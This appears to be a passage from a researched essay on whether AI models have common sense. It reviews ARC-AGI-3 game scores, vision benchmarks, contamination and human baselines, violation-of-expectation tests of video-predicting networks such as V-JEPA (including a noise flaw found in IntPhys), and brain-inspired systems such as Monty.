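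*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) lists what a player of its games needs to know beforehand: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things act in pursuit of goals. This knowledge is roughly the part of common sense that some psychologists think infants are born with. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

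Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, and in keeping with his emphasis on efficient learning, the score depends on the number of actions as well as on finishing. If people who finished a level needed a median of *h* actions and the model needed *a*, the model's credit for that level is about

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the median player gets a quarter of the credit. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that play these games, explains that later levels have more weight. ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best human player on each level. It switched to the median because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

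The best models scored below 1% in March 2026. The later scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 10.05% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

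ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The records help explain these early failures because they show the models' reasoning during play. Most often, a model noticed what a key did but never used it in a plan. In the game cd82, Opus had found the key that turns the bucket by its fourth step and the key that applies paint by its sixth, but it never combined them. Models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. Some wins were accidental. Opus beat the first level of one game with a wrong idea of what clicking did, carried that idea into the second level and never recovered.

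According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, the strongest GPT-6 model, wrote itself terse notes in its own shorthand, which its predecessors had not done. The notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves it still had to make. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By the 2025 theorem about agents, play this reliable suggests that Astra had a predictive model of the games, which would count against LeCun's complaint that current systems can't predict the results of their actions.

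Astra has two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, because it was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model in a test that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. A game takes hundreds of moves, and the harness sends the model new requests throughout. In ARC Prize's standard harness, only the notes the model has saved carry over from one request to the next, so if it works out what a key does but doesn't write it down, it has to work it out again. The other harness uses OpenAI's own system for long conversations, which keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses it when it gets too long.

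Neither harness gives any information about the rules, so the extra points came from memory. The change raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning setting and from 17.5% to 98.0% at the low setting. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too, so the scores with memory are the better comparison with human players. The models from the spring played in the standard harness and scored under 1%, far below Astra's scores in that same harness. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage in the standard harness as well.

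The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In cd82, for example, the same key always turns the bucket, whereas a driver cannot be sure whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out, and cannot undo a mistake.

### Puzzles for children

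The engineers of 2020 wanted help with sight, and the gap between models and people was still wide there at the start of 2026. In one puzzle, a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core are each joined by a winding line to a coloured bin. The lines cross several times, and the task is to find which bin each item goes in. A child does this by running a finger along the line. Gemini 3 Pro, then the strongest model at such puzzles, followed the correct line from the cup at first, but switched to another at a crossing and matched the cup to the wrong bin.

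The puzzle comes from *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested multimodal models, large language models that also take images or video as input, on 388 puzzles. The researchers based the puzzles on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development, and minimized the need for words and cultural knowledge. The 22 types of puzzle include mazes, matching an object to its shadow and spotting the odd one out. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

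Models did best on puzzles with a rule that can be put into words, such as a pattern that turns by a fixed amount at each step. They did worst at counting stacked blocks when some were hidden behind others. The adults got all of these right, and the best model got 20.5%. Chen and colleagues think the models turn pictures into something like a description and lose the details that don't fit into words. For example, "it curves down and to the left" describes many lines, so it isn't enough to tell which line to follow where two cross.

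Chen and colleagues also gave a short, 20-puzzle version of the test, which fits into one school lesson, to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored lower than the three-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

Eight months later Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, included BabyVision in a much larger comparison. They ran six models on 55 existing tests and grouped the results into 34 abilities. GPT-6 Astra led on most of them, and its scores for some abilities that matter in everyday life look like this:

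| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in flat images | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D or across several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Telling apart things that look alike | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Reasoning about driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Recognizing what is in an image | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |

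Human scores existed for 16 of the 34 abilities, and the best model matched or beat them on five: reading text, understanding documents and charts, visual mathematics, spatial reasoning in flat images, and questions about medical images. People learn most of these at school or later. Models still tended to be better at what people study than at what they pick up as toddlers, though less so than before.

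Rasheed and colleagues also compared the models with specialist programs, each built for one visual job. Astra beat the specialists at finding objects in images and tracing their outlines, but it was well behind at measuring. Its error was about 40% larger than the specialist's in judging distance, and more than twice as large in reconstructing a 3D scene from several pictures. Asked to brighten a dark photograph of four pins in a bowling alley, Astra, working with an image generator, produced a convincing picture that showed five.

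Extra processing closed some gaps. Counting improved when the model marked each object before adding them up, and using tools typically raised costs by no more than a fifth. More reasoning helped with placing objects in 3D, but it could cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest reasoning setting, sometimes for very little gain.

### What a scene implies

Three further studies from October and November 2026 used new questions, and the models did much worse on them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the example of the ball that rolls into the road. Its 522 tasks use photographs and silent video clips, and the answer is never directly visible. The questions include whether a car can fit between two parked ones, why a man stopped running after a bus, and which way a train will go now that somebody has moved the lever. The researchers removed questions that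 could be answered by looking more closely at one part of the picture, as well as those that needed expert knowledge. They also required all reviewers to agree on the answer, and kept 15% of the 3,466 drafts.

Twenty people answered in their own words and got 93.1% right. GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6%. Without the picture or video, Astra got 6.6%, so the answers could not be guessed from the wording of the questions, unlike those to the Winograd schemas. People were unsure on 63 of the tasks but still got 86% of those right.

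Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53% of them, the model had misjudged something visible, such as the size of an object, the direction a person was facing or who somebody was. In another 41%, it had missed or misjudged something the picture only implied, such as a motive or the number of things behind an obstacle. In only 5% had it observed correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. The most common single mistake, at 21%, was overlooking the key clue.

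Failures of sight are hard to separate from failures of common sense, although these figures might seem to show that the problem is sight. On questions about social roles, 40% of the failures came from misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role. To see that the woman by the door is the manager rather than a customer, a viewer needs to know how managers and customers behave. The viewer also needs to know which clues matter, which is a large part of what people mean by common sense. Davis and Marcus used the chair behind the kitchen table to show that recognition depends on such knowledge.

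More reasoning did not reliably help. When the researchers raised Astra's reasoning setting from high to the next level, its score on working out what had happened before a picture fell from 64% to 50%. It helped more to let models crop, enlarge and re-examine the images, which Guo and colleagues did on 388 of the tasks, using a harness built for programming. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and Astra reached 59.3%, the highest score of all. The gains came mostly from finding clues the models had overlooked and correcting things they had misidentified. The models still assumed that things that overlap in a picture are next to each other in space about as often as before (102 cases before, 101 after), and enlarging a picture does not show how far apart they are.

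Depth may not be a barrier for every model, though. Astra scored 22% on questions about whether someone or something can physically get to a place, while Claude Opus 5.5, a weaker model overall, scored 59%. The models were trained in broadly the same way, so a difference this large makes the weakness look more like a gap in training than a limit of the method.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on simpler visual tasks in *HumanSightBench*. They collected 2,876 questions and kept only those that three ordinary adults each answered correctly within 60 seconds. Then they removed the questions that models found easy. Astra scored highest of the eight models, at 65.6%. The scoring was lenient because a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each attempt at every question would score about the same.

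All four of the leading models misread the misspelled word "cirto" in a comic-book speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout". When shown a fox that had its head turned towards the viewer but was looking to the left, the models answered that it was looking at the viewer. In both cases, background knowledge, which usually helps perception, led the models to give the usual answer instead of the one in the picture, much as BrainBench's models chose to walk to the boatyard.

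The models did worst at counting, where the best score was 27.5%. One published example has 106 rings of the right colour, and the models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. It is a strange item for a test of things people find easy, because someone with 60 seconds would have to count nearly two rings a second. The researchers' rules also exclude questions that need extensive counting.

A model can also recognize an object without locating its exact edges. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model an image and has it write a program that draws the answer, such as the outline of every object or the part of a floor hidden by furniture. The researchers then run the program on a computer that has no access to the image, so the model can't use ready-made vision software to do the work. Across 54 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both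 scored 60.2.

All ten models scored 14 to 36 points higher for getting the general content right than for getting the pixels right. They did worse on real photographs than on computer-generated scenes. Gemini's score fell from 73.8 to 40.8 and Claude's from 72.4 to 25.4, although the photographs came with different tasks, which may explain some of the drop. No people took the test. On a task that involved tracing blood vessels in the eye, a specialist program scored 97.5 and the best general model scored 18.8, so the image contained the information needed. Each model did each task once, and most tasks had a single image, so small differences between models mean little.

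### Contamination, human samples and tools

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions or many similar ones, a problem called contamination. The ARC Prize Foundation believes contamination affected the two puzzle sets that came before ARC-AGI-3. Those puzzles represent colours by numbers. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think without explaining the code, the model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, which suggests that its training data included many such puzzles. Keeping the test questions secret only partly prevents contamination, because a developer can use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those.

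The 55 games behind the main ARC-AGI-3 scores are not public, but another 25 are, and players had submitted nearly a million results on them by the time the foundation released its human data. Developers could therefore have trained their models on similar games. If varied practice taught a network to handle games it had never met, that would still be evidence that current learning principles work, as it was when Li and Webb's networks learned a rule from 100,000 examples. But the network would have learned less efficiently than a person does. Contamination can't explain the failures on the newest vision tests, because any contamination would have raised those scores.

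The human scores in these comparisons are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Nine people took SimpleBench, answering 25 questions each, or 225 in total. Even if every answer were independent, chance alone would give their average score a 95% range of roughly 79% to 89%. All the scores that Tabbit lists for September fall inside that range, so it is fair to call the best models and these nine people level. BabyVision's adults all had university degrees, and its children came from one school.

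For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested 458 members of the public, a far better sample. But its claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and only 2 of 12 players finished the game called sp80. The median number of actions for each level also leaves out everyone who failed to finish it. A model that scores 100% has therefore done better than a typical person, who would often get stuck. The human scores in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* are high partly because Guo and colleagues kept only questions on which reviewers agreed.

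How researchers choose the questions matters just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 for counting in Rasheed and colleagues' comparison but 27.5% in HumanSightBench. The tests differ in several ways, but one obvious reason for the gap is that Su and colleagues had removed the questions that models found easy. A test made up of questions a model is likely to get wrong is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate how often those mistakes would occur in ordinary use. These results may also be out of date, because none of the vision studies included GPT-6.2, which came out in mid-November, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months.

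Tools make comparisons even harder. ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own programs, and it wrote a maze solver and software that predicted the movements of guards. The human players could not run code and had no notepad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint work of a model and its tools. A test without tools better shows what training can put into a network. A self-driving car, however, has to be judged by what the whole system can do in the time available. A driver approaching a gap between two parked cars has a second or two, whereas Claude Opus 5 took a median of 72 steps per task to reach its 51.3% on the questions about implied meaning.

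Tests also differ from real streets because a test question can reveal which details matter. Asking a model whether a car will fit through a gap tells it that the gap matters, and this is the kind of clue that models most often missed. The ARC-AGI-3 games avoid this problem by giving no instructions, but they don't include street scenes. Experiments that measure whether a network registers surprise at an impossible event also avoid it, because they don't require asking the network anything.

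## Experiments on learning everyday physics from video

Psychologists use violation-of-expectation tests to find out what babies expect. They show a baby two nearly identical events, one possible and one impossible, and measure how long it looks at each. In one pair, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the ball is either there or gone. Babies tend to look longer at the impossible event, presumably because they expected something else.

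Researchers now give similar tests to networks that predict video, measuring prediction error instead of looking time. The tests cover principles that babies grasp early: objects continue to exist when out of sight (object permanence), move along unbroken paths (continuity), don't pass through each other (solidity), and fall when nothing holds them up. If a network learned all this just by predicting video, current learning principles would be enough for one of the most basic parts of common sense.

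### Simulators, pixels and representations

In 2013, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people understand a scene by running a rough simulation of it, and they wrote a program that did this for stacks of blocks. The programmers supplied all the physics, so the program had almost nothing to learn. It estimated where each block was, with some random error, and then ran a physics simulator like the ones in video games. It did this many times and used the share of runs in which the tower fell as its estimate of the chance that it would fall.

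*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) describes two later systems that also represent a scene as a set of objects. ADEPT, from 2019, combines coarse descriptions of the objects with built-in physics, and its developers compared its surprise with people's judgments. PLATO, from 2022, is a neural network that learns from video what to expect. It has no built-in physics, but its designers gave it a separate internal description for each object and outlines showing where the objects were.

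Other networks have no built-in idea of an object and predict the missing pixels of a video directly, including many details that don't matter, such as the exact pattern of light on moving leaves. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) studies a design between these two extremes. The network, V-JEPA, predicts a compact internal description of the video, called a representation, and learns what that description should contain. LeCun, a co-author, favours this kind of model over language models.

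DARPA, the US military's research agency, had already set out to give machines the knowledge of infants. Its Machine Common Sense programme, announced in 2018, had two strands. One aimed to build systems that learn about objects, agents and places from experience, as children do in their first 18 months, and to test them with tasks from developmental psychology. The other aimed to answer written questions using knowledge gathered from the web. The results DARPA publicized in 2022 came from robots. After training in simulation, walking robots adapted to unfamiliar ground and shifting loads, and a robot hand grasped new objects. These skills are useful, but they don't require a robot to understand that a hidden object still exists.

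### How V-JEPA measures surprise

V-JEPA trains on ordinary video without labels. The training program hides a large region of a clip for the clip's whole length. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into lists of numbers, the representation. A second network, the predictor, uses these numbers to predict the representation of the hidden part. A copy of the encoder, which receives the full clip, supplies the correct answer. Training then adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error

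$$\lVert p(f(x)) - \bar f(y) \rVert_1$$

where *x* is the visible part, *y* the hidden part, *f* the encoder, *f* with a bar its copy and *p* the predictor. The double lines with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists.

If the encoder gave every video the same list of numbers, the prediction would always be right, but the network would have learned nothing. To discourage this, training sets the copy's weights to a slow running average of the encoder's instead of adjusting them directly, so the target changes only gradually. All of this still falls within the principles that Sämann and colleagues doubted.

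After training ends, the researchers test the network by giving it the first frames of a video, and it predicts the representation of the frames that follow. The encoder then computes the representation of the real frames. The surprise is the average difference between the two representations.

Suppose that a representation had only three numbers (real ones are far longer). A ball rolls behind a screen, and for the moment when the screen drops the predictor gives (0.80, 0.10, 0.50). If the ball is there, the encoder gives (0.71, 0.16, 0.47), and the surprise is

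$$\frac{0.09 + 0.06 + 0.03}{3} = 0.06$$

If the ball is gone, the encoder gives (0.10, 0.90, 0.50), and the surprise is

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.80 + 0.00}{3} = 0.50$$

The score for a whole video is usually its average surprise over many short windows. If each video has ten windows, and all have a surprise of 0.06 except one in the impossible video with 0.5, the possible video averages 0.06 and the impossible one 0.104. The network gets the pair right because the impossible video has the higher score.

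This rule doesn't test whether the missing ball caused the difference. If an irrelevant detail added 0.05 to each of the other nine windows of the possible video, its average would rise to 0.105 and the network would get the pair wrong. An irrelevant detail in the impossible video could just as easily produce a correct answer.

### A near-perfect score and a flaw in the test

Garrido and colleagues used three collections of paired videos, on which guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which has simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also computer-generated, and 62% on InfLevel, which has filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random weights, as did two multimodal models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The multimodal models produce text rather than predictions of video, so the researchers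 asked them which of the two videos was impossible.

V-JEPA's scores varied a lot between principles. On GRASP, a smaller version got 98% of the pairs right for support and 75% for gravity, compared with 58% and 55% for random networks. It was not reliably better than random networks on solidity, collisions or changes of colour. On InfLevel it did well only on object permanence, and did no better than random networks on gravity and solidity. In the InfLevel videos about gravity and solidity, an earlier event determines what is possible later, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time. For each model and principle, the researchers used the length of past video that gave the best score, so all these figures are best cases.

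V-JEPA seemed to need surprisingly little unique video. When Garrido and colleagues trained it on 128 hours of tutorial videos, repeated about 2,000 times, it still got more than 70% of the pairs right for every principle in IntPhys. The repetition kept the total amount of training the same, equivalent to 30 years of video. The content of the videos also mattered, since training only on short clips of people handling objects left the network almost at chance.

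In November 2026, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues at Meta, one of whom had also worked on the 2025 paper, reported a flaw in IntPhys that casts doubt on the 98% score. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, they explain that many of the impossible videos in IntPhys join the start of one possible video to the end of another. Each original video has its own faint noise, of one or two brightness levels out of 255, so the noise changes at the join. They wrote a program that finds the first frame at which the two videos of a pair differ and labels as impossible the one whose background changes more there. It scored 99.8% without modeling objects or motion.

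The team then fixed the videos so that the noise no longer changed and retested several networks, including successors of V-JEPA and their own new predictor, AVJ-WM.

| Network | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, large | 70.3% | 58.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, huge | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% |

The team did not retest the network that had scored 98%, so its corrected score is unknown, though it is probably far lower. The available corrected scores are still well above chance, since guessing on 6,480 pairs would almost always give between 49% and 51%. The huge version of V-JEPA 2 got 83% of the continuity pairs and 72% of the permanence pairs right, but only 53% of those in which an object changes shape. Networks can therefore learn something about continuity and permanence from prediction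 alone, though much less than the original result suggested.

Newer networks of this type have not solved GRASP either. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which adds physical measurements over time to the training video, reports a score of 57.8%, 2.2 percentage points more than a matched network trained on video alone.

### More realistic scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced a harder test, because V-JEPA's score left no room for improvement on the old one. The new videos have realistic lighting, shadows and backgrounds, and in many of them the camera moves. They come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or goes straight on. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a network can't do well just by preferring one kind of movement.

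People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly, by majority vote among three viewers. V-JEPA 2 got 57.5%, and the best multimodal model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 55.6%. Even these scores overstate the networks' ability, because Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most of them and reported the best result. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues chose the settings using separate videos, a V-JEPA 2 model of the same size scored 53.8%. Every video predictor they tested scored within the range that coin-flipping would produce.

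Multimodal models have since moved well ahead. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite scores of 77.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Gemini 4 Argon on a version of the test in which a model judges each video on its own. The figures come from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, CAIS runs the tests itself, so all models face the same conditions. The answers for the main set of videos are public, so contamination may have raised the scores. Still, the results are awkward for LeCun's position, because models built around language now do better on this test than networks designed to predict video.

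The models also have clear limits. Villar-Corrales and colleagues made a version of the shell game, in which a ball is under one of three cups. The model first gets examples that link unfamiliar sounds to movements of the cups. It then gets only a sequence of sounds and has to pick the picture that shows where the ball ended up. People got 84% right. Gemini 4 Argon got 51% when choosing between two options, and no other model beat chance either.

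### Causes of a high prediction error

Even a good score on paired videos doesn't establish what caused the difference in surprise. An object that jumps from one place to another breaks the laws of physics, but it also produces a pattern of motion that rarely occurs in ordinary video. A network could predict such patterns badly without having any expectations about objects.

Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, distinguished between these explanations by flipping videos and playing them backwards. A mirror image of a possible event is still possible. If a video involves gravity or momentum, turning it upside down or reversing it makes the event impossible, although the basic statistics of the motion stay the same. On GRASP, V-JEPA correctly showed higher surprise for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirror images.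 On IntPhys, it showed higher surprise for mirror images but not for the other two. The lack of surprise at reversed videos may not mean much, because a ball rolling steadily along the floor looks much the same in reverse, but physics doesn't explain the surprise at mirror images.

Xu and Cai tested whether a network's surprise occurs where and when the violation does. They marked where and when each impossible event becomes visible, and calculated the surprise there as well as for the whole video. For one network, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs. The network got 24 pairs right only by the local measure and 19 only by the overall one.

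That network was at an early stage of its training, however, and it was wrong by both measures on another 60 pairs. It scored 44% overall and 47% locally, so it had not learned to tell possible from impossible. The two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs both before training and at the end of it, and accuracy was still near 50%, so agreement between them is not a sign of understanding. The comparison is more informative for networks that did better than chance. One of these got about 80% of continuity pairs right by the overall measure but only 54% by the local one, so most of its success did not come from responding to the violation. A V-JEPA with the same size and training data as the best one in the 2025 study scored about 68% overall and 73% locally, which suggests that it did respond to the violation.

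*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a network's prediction error, or "surprise", can depend on something other than whether an event is physically possible. The researchers made videos in which a ball drops towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at that height or keeps falling. Physically, the ball must stop at the platform and keep falling through the opening, but V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both cases. If the researchers had tested only the opening, the network would have seemed to understand that unsupported things fall.

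Other changes unrelated to physics also affected the error. Shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered it, while repeating a single frame, so that nothing moved, usually raised it.

Hristov and colleagues also tried the method without pairs. They chose a cut-off from separate videos and counted any video with a higher error as impossible. This wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform. Outside the laboratory, a surprise score would have to work without pairs. A car's camera, for example, records only what happened, with no matching video of what should have happened.

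### Knowledge that the error does not show

A network might contain knowledge about physics that its prediction error doesn't reveal. Researchers look for this knowledge by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal numbers. If the probe can distinguish possible events from impossible ones, those numbers must contain the information needed to do so.

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, probed V-JEPA networks, pixel-predicting networks and a video generator. They used a strict version of IntPhys 2, in which a set of four videos counts as correct only if both possible videos score higher than both impossible ones. Guessing would get one set in six right. The best probe on VideoMAE, a pixel-predicting network, got 73.9% of the sets right, compared with 66.0% for V-JEPA 2 and 49.7% for the video generator.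 *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found smaller differences between networks on the same videos. Its probes on several generators and encoders judged videos one at a time, and all scored between about 55% and 68%.

These results count against the claim by Garrido and colleagues that predicting in a learned representation is the key to learning physics, because a network trained to predict pixels seems to contain at least as much of the information. But the estimates depend heavily on the probe. Hristov and colleagues used a much simpler probe on the same collection and got 58% for V-JEPA 2 and 49% for a later VideoMAE, where guessing gives 50%. A more powerful probe can find information that is encoded in a more complicated way, but it can also learn some of the task from the labelled examples. The ranking of the networks is also uncertain because Punzo and colleagues had only 51 sets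 of videos for their final test.

The surprise score can miss information held in a model's earlier layers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that V-JEPA 2's middle layers worked better for violation-of-expectation tests than its final ones, possibly because the last layers specialize in the training task. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also reports that accuracy peaked at an early layer, at 70.1%, but this was on the original IntPhys, and the flaw in the videos may have raised the accuracy.

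Punzo and colleagues point out that a probe shows what information is available, not whether the network uses it. A network could therefore hold information without using it, like the models that identified what a key did in an ARC-AGI-3 game but never used that information in a plan. By Brachman and Levesque's definition, knowledge that a system never uses is not common sense.

### Video from infants' head cameras

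Unlike a network trained on cookery tutorials, babies see the same rooms and toys day after day, from close up, and often choose what to look at. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters by training a V-JEPA network on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

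The network scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. A VideoMAE trained on the same recordings scored 53%, the V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. Su, LeGris and colleagues concluded that changing the amount and type of visual data may not be enough, and that networks may also need information about the child's own movements.

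Another possible explanation for the scores is that the test was too hard to show which training data are better, since every network was close to chance. The infant-video network had also had very little training. Xu and Cai worked out from its saved files that it had processed about 260 hours of video, less than one pass through the collection. Garrido and colleagues' 128-hour network had processed around a thousand times as much by repeating its clips.

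Xu and Cai trained their own V-JEPA on BabyView, a newer collection of about 868 hours of head-camera video, and gave it about 1,500 hours of training. Its accuracy was near 50% on the test videos made for PLATO and in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys when they measured surprise only at the violation. This is still a small amount of training and far less than a child sees. At ten waking hours a day, 868 hours is less than three months. Head-camera video has not helped so far, but these experiments are not a fair comparison between a network and a baby.

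### Predicting the results of actions

V-JEPA learns only from video and can't take into account the effect of an action, such as somebody pushing a cup. Garrido and colleagues suggested that a learner might have to handle objects to understand collisions. Later systems include actions as an input. V-JEPA 2's developers kept its trained encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, together with data on the robot's movements. They reported that robot arms could then pick up and place objects in laboratories absent from the training data.

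Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel, a much smaller system of this kind, on recordings of images and actions from simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position. Training takes a few hours on a single graphics chip. To plan, the system receives images of the current scene and the goal. It generates many random sequences of actions, predicts the representation each would lead to, and keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's representation. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. After carrying out the first few actions, it plans again from a new camera image. Computing a complete plan takes less than a second.

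Unlike passive video, these recordings include actions. If many of those actions were random, they come close to experiments, which can answer questions about causes that observation alone cannot. The planning results are more practical evidence than surprise scores, because a system that reaches its goals must be predicting at least some consequences correctly.

Surprise has been no more reliable here, though. Maes and colleagues found that the error rose sharply when an object jumped to a random place, and much less when it changed colour. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) repeated the comparison and found a less clear difference. In a simple task with two rooms, LeWorldModel's response to a jump was only 1.3 times its response to a change of colour. A version with the same basic learning principles, but trained to compare different actions from the same starting point, raised the ratio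 to 7.5. On two other tasks, the ratios rose from 2.5 to 3.4 and from 1.9 to 3.0.

Planning works only over short distances so far. In a navigation test by Villar-Corrales and colleagues in simulated houses, AVJ-WM reached more than 90% of goals two seconds away, but only 1.7% of goals in other rooms five to ten metres away and none of those farther off. A program trained by trial and error in the simulator reached about a quarter of the goals in other rooms, so the task is difficult but possible.

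### Does the knowledge have to be innate?

Some psychologists think that people are born with knowledge of objects and space, or develop it very early, and call this core knowledge. Garrido and colleagues argued that V-JEPA challenges this view because it learned basic physics without a built-in notion of an object.

The argument is sound, but only for what the networks have learned. A single network that discovers continuity without such a notion is enough to refute the claim that no learner could, and V-JEPA 2's 83% on the repaired continuity videos is decent evidence that one has. But the networks are at or near chance on solidity, and the experiment with the falling ball suggests that a good score on gravity can have nothing to do with support. The experiments don't show that prediction is enough to learn these principles.

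These experiments are also weak evidence about how babies come to understand everyday physics. A child may be born with knowledge that a network can learn from 30 years' worth of video. Researchers have found some of the same expectations in chicks, which makes it more plausible that evolution supplies part of the knowledge. But a network's failure to learn something from infant video doesn't prove that infants are born knowing it, because infants also touch things, drop them and crawl after them.

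The dispute about babies matters little to the doubt about current learning principles, because designers can build separate objects into a network and then train it in the usual way, as PLATO's designers did in 2022. A version without separate objects learned far less from the same videos, which is a good reason to think built-in structure can make learning more efficient. But PLATO's videos were simple animations, and its designers supplied an outline of every object, which nobody can do for a car on a busy street.

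## Brain-inspired systems meant to lead to general intelligence

Researchers who model AI on the brain want to build in much more than PLATO's separate objects. Eth, whom Sämann and colleagues cited for their remark about the brain, described three main routes to AGI. Programmers can devise the algorithms from scratch, borrow some key features of the brain (which Eth called neuromorphic AGI), or scan one particular person's brain and run a model of it on a computer (whole-brain emulation). The neuromorphic route requires a better understanding of the brain's principles, and emulation requires far more detail. The large models behind chatbots come closest to the from-scratch route, though their units loosely resemble neurons.

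Eth agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that borrowing ideas from the brain was the most dangerous route to general intelligence. A system based loosely on the brain would be messier than one designed from scratch, and therefore harder to align with human values. It would also lack the compassion that an emulation might inherit from the person whose brain it copied. Researchers have continued to borrow from the brain, and recent examples include Monty, AXIOM and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

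### Monty: recognizing objects by moving over them

The neocortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, consists of many similar columns of neurons. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that mammals owe their intelligence to the repetition of this one unit. Jeff Hawkins and colleagues later added, in the Thousand Brains Theory, that each column learns complete models of objects by tracking where a sensor, such as a fingertip, is on the object. Monty, a program named after Mountcastle, is the first to implement the whole theory. In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) measured what it can do.

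Monty's version of a column is a learning module. Its sensor covers only a small patch of an object at a time, and measures where the patch is, which way the surface faces, how it curves and what colour it is. During learning, the researchers tell Monty which object it is sensing and how they have turned the object. Monty moves the sensor around and stores each observation at its location in the object's own coordinate system, called its reference frame.

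Monty stores each observation in one step, without reducing an error or computing a gradient, so it does not use the learning principles that Sämann and colleagues doubted. Leadholm and colleagues compare this process to Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger.

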